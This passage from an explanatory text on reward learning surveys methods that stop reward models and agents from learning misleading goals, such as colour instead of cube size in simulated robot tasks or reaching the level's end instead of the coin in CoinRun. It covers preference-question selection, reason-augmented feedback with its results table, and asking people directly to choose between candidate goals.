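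Their method, IMPEC, places each selected attempt in a ranking of all earlier ones, so that a few answers imply many comparisons. The average score rose from 12.9 with ordinary training to 18.1 in the water task without obstacles, and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a version with lava. Over five runs per task, scores improved mostly because fewer runs learned the misleading goal. The evidence is weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and gains were small on two of the six tasks. A rule for selecting questions can use only the differences that the recorded attempts contain, and choosing individual pairs by expected information gain, the rule that made DemPref's questions easier to answer, was often no better than ordinary training.

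Asking people for reasons may supply the missing distinction without a new scene. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, pair each comparison with a short explanation, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the explanation into a direction $\psi$ in the space where the reward model represents attempts. If $\phi$ represents an attempt, the part that matches the reason is

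$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,$$

and the rest is $\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$. Training uses the matching part to explain the preference and pushes the scores from the remaining part to be equal for the two attempts. In the example with the cubes, this means fitting the choice with $u$ and penalising $v^2$, so the model with 4 points for size and none for colour wins even though every comparison shows the familiar pair.

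Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with tasks that involved handling the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right attempt at picking up a cube after the swap. The basic experiment used 1,000 comparisons per task.

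| Training data | Two tasks, exact positions | Four tasks, exact positions | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for picking up only | 54% | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| Comparisons for all tasks | 60% | 71% | 17% | 53% |
| The same, with reasons | 82% | 77% | 71% | 96% |

With exact positions, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was close to chance, much like that of the model above with 2 points for each cue. With images it did much worse than chance, so it was relying on colour. Adding tasks helped even without reasons, because the colours differed between tasks. Reasons usually helped further, but in the four-task test with exact positions they lowered accuracy on pulling a cube from 91% to 86%.

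People would not have to explain every answer, since accuracy on the picking-up task was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Reasons also helped on an unfamiliar task, placing an object without a wall in the way, where accuracy rose from 55% to 66%. But a program generated every comparison and reason from the known score. Real people may give vague reasons or mention something other than what drove their choice, and this method would then train the reward model to rely on the wrong feature.

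Armstrong and colleagues tried asking directly about the goal in CoinRun. Their system watched 50 new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". It could then show a person one image that scored highly under each goal and ask which was correct. With that answer and further practice, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone reached 65.4%.

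One answer was useful because the system had already found the two goals that the answer had to distinguish. Armstrong and colleagues' company has not published the algorithm that found these goals, and their paper tests it on only one game, where the alternative goal was already well known.
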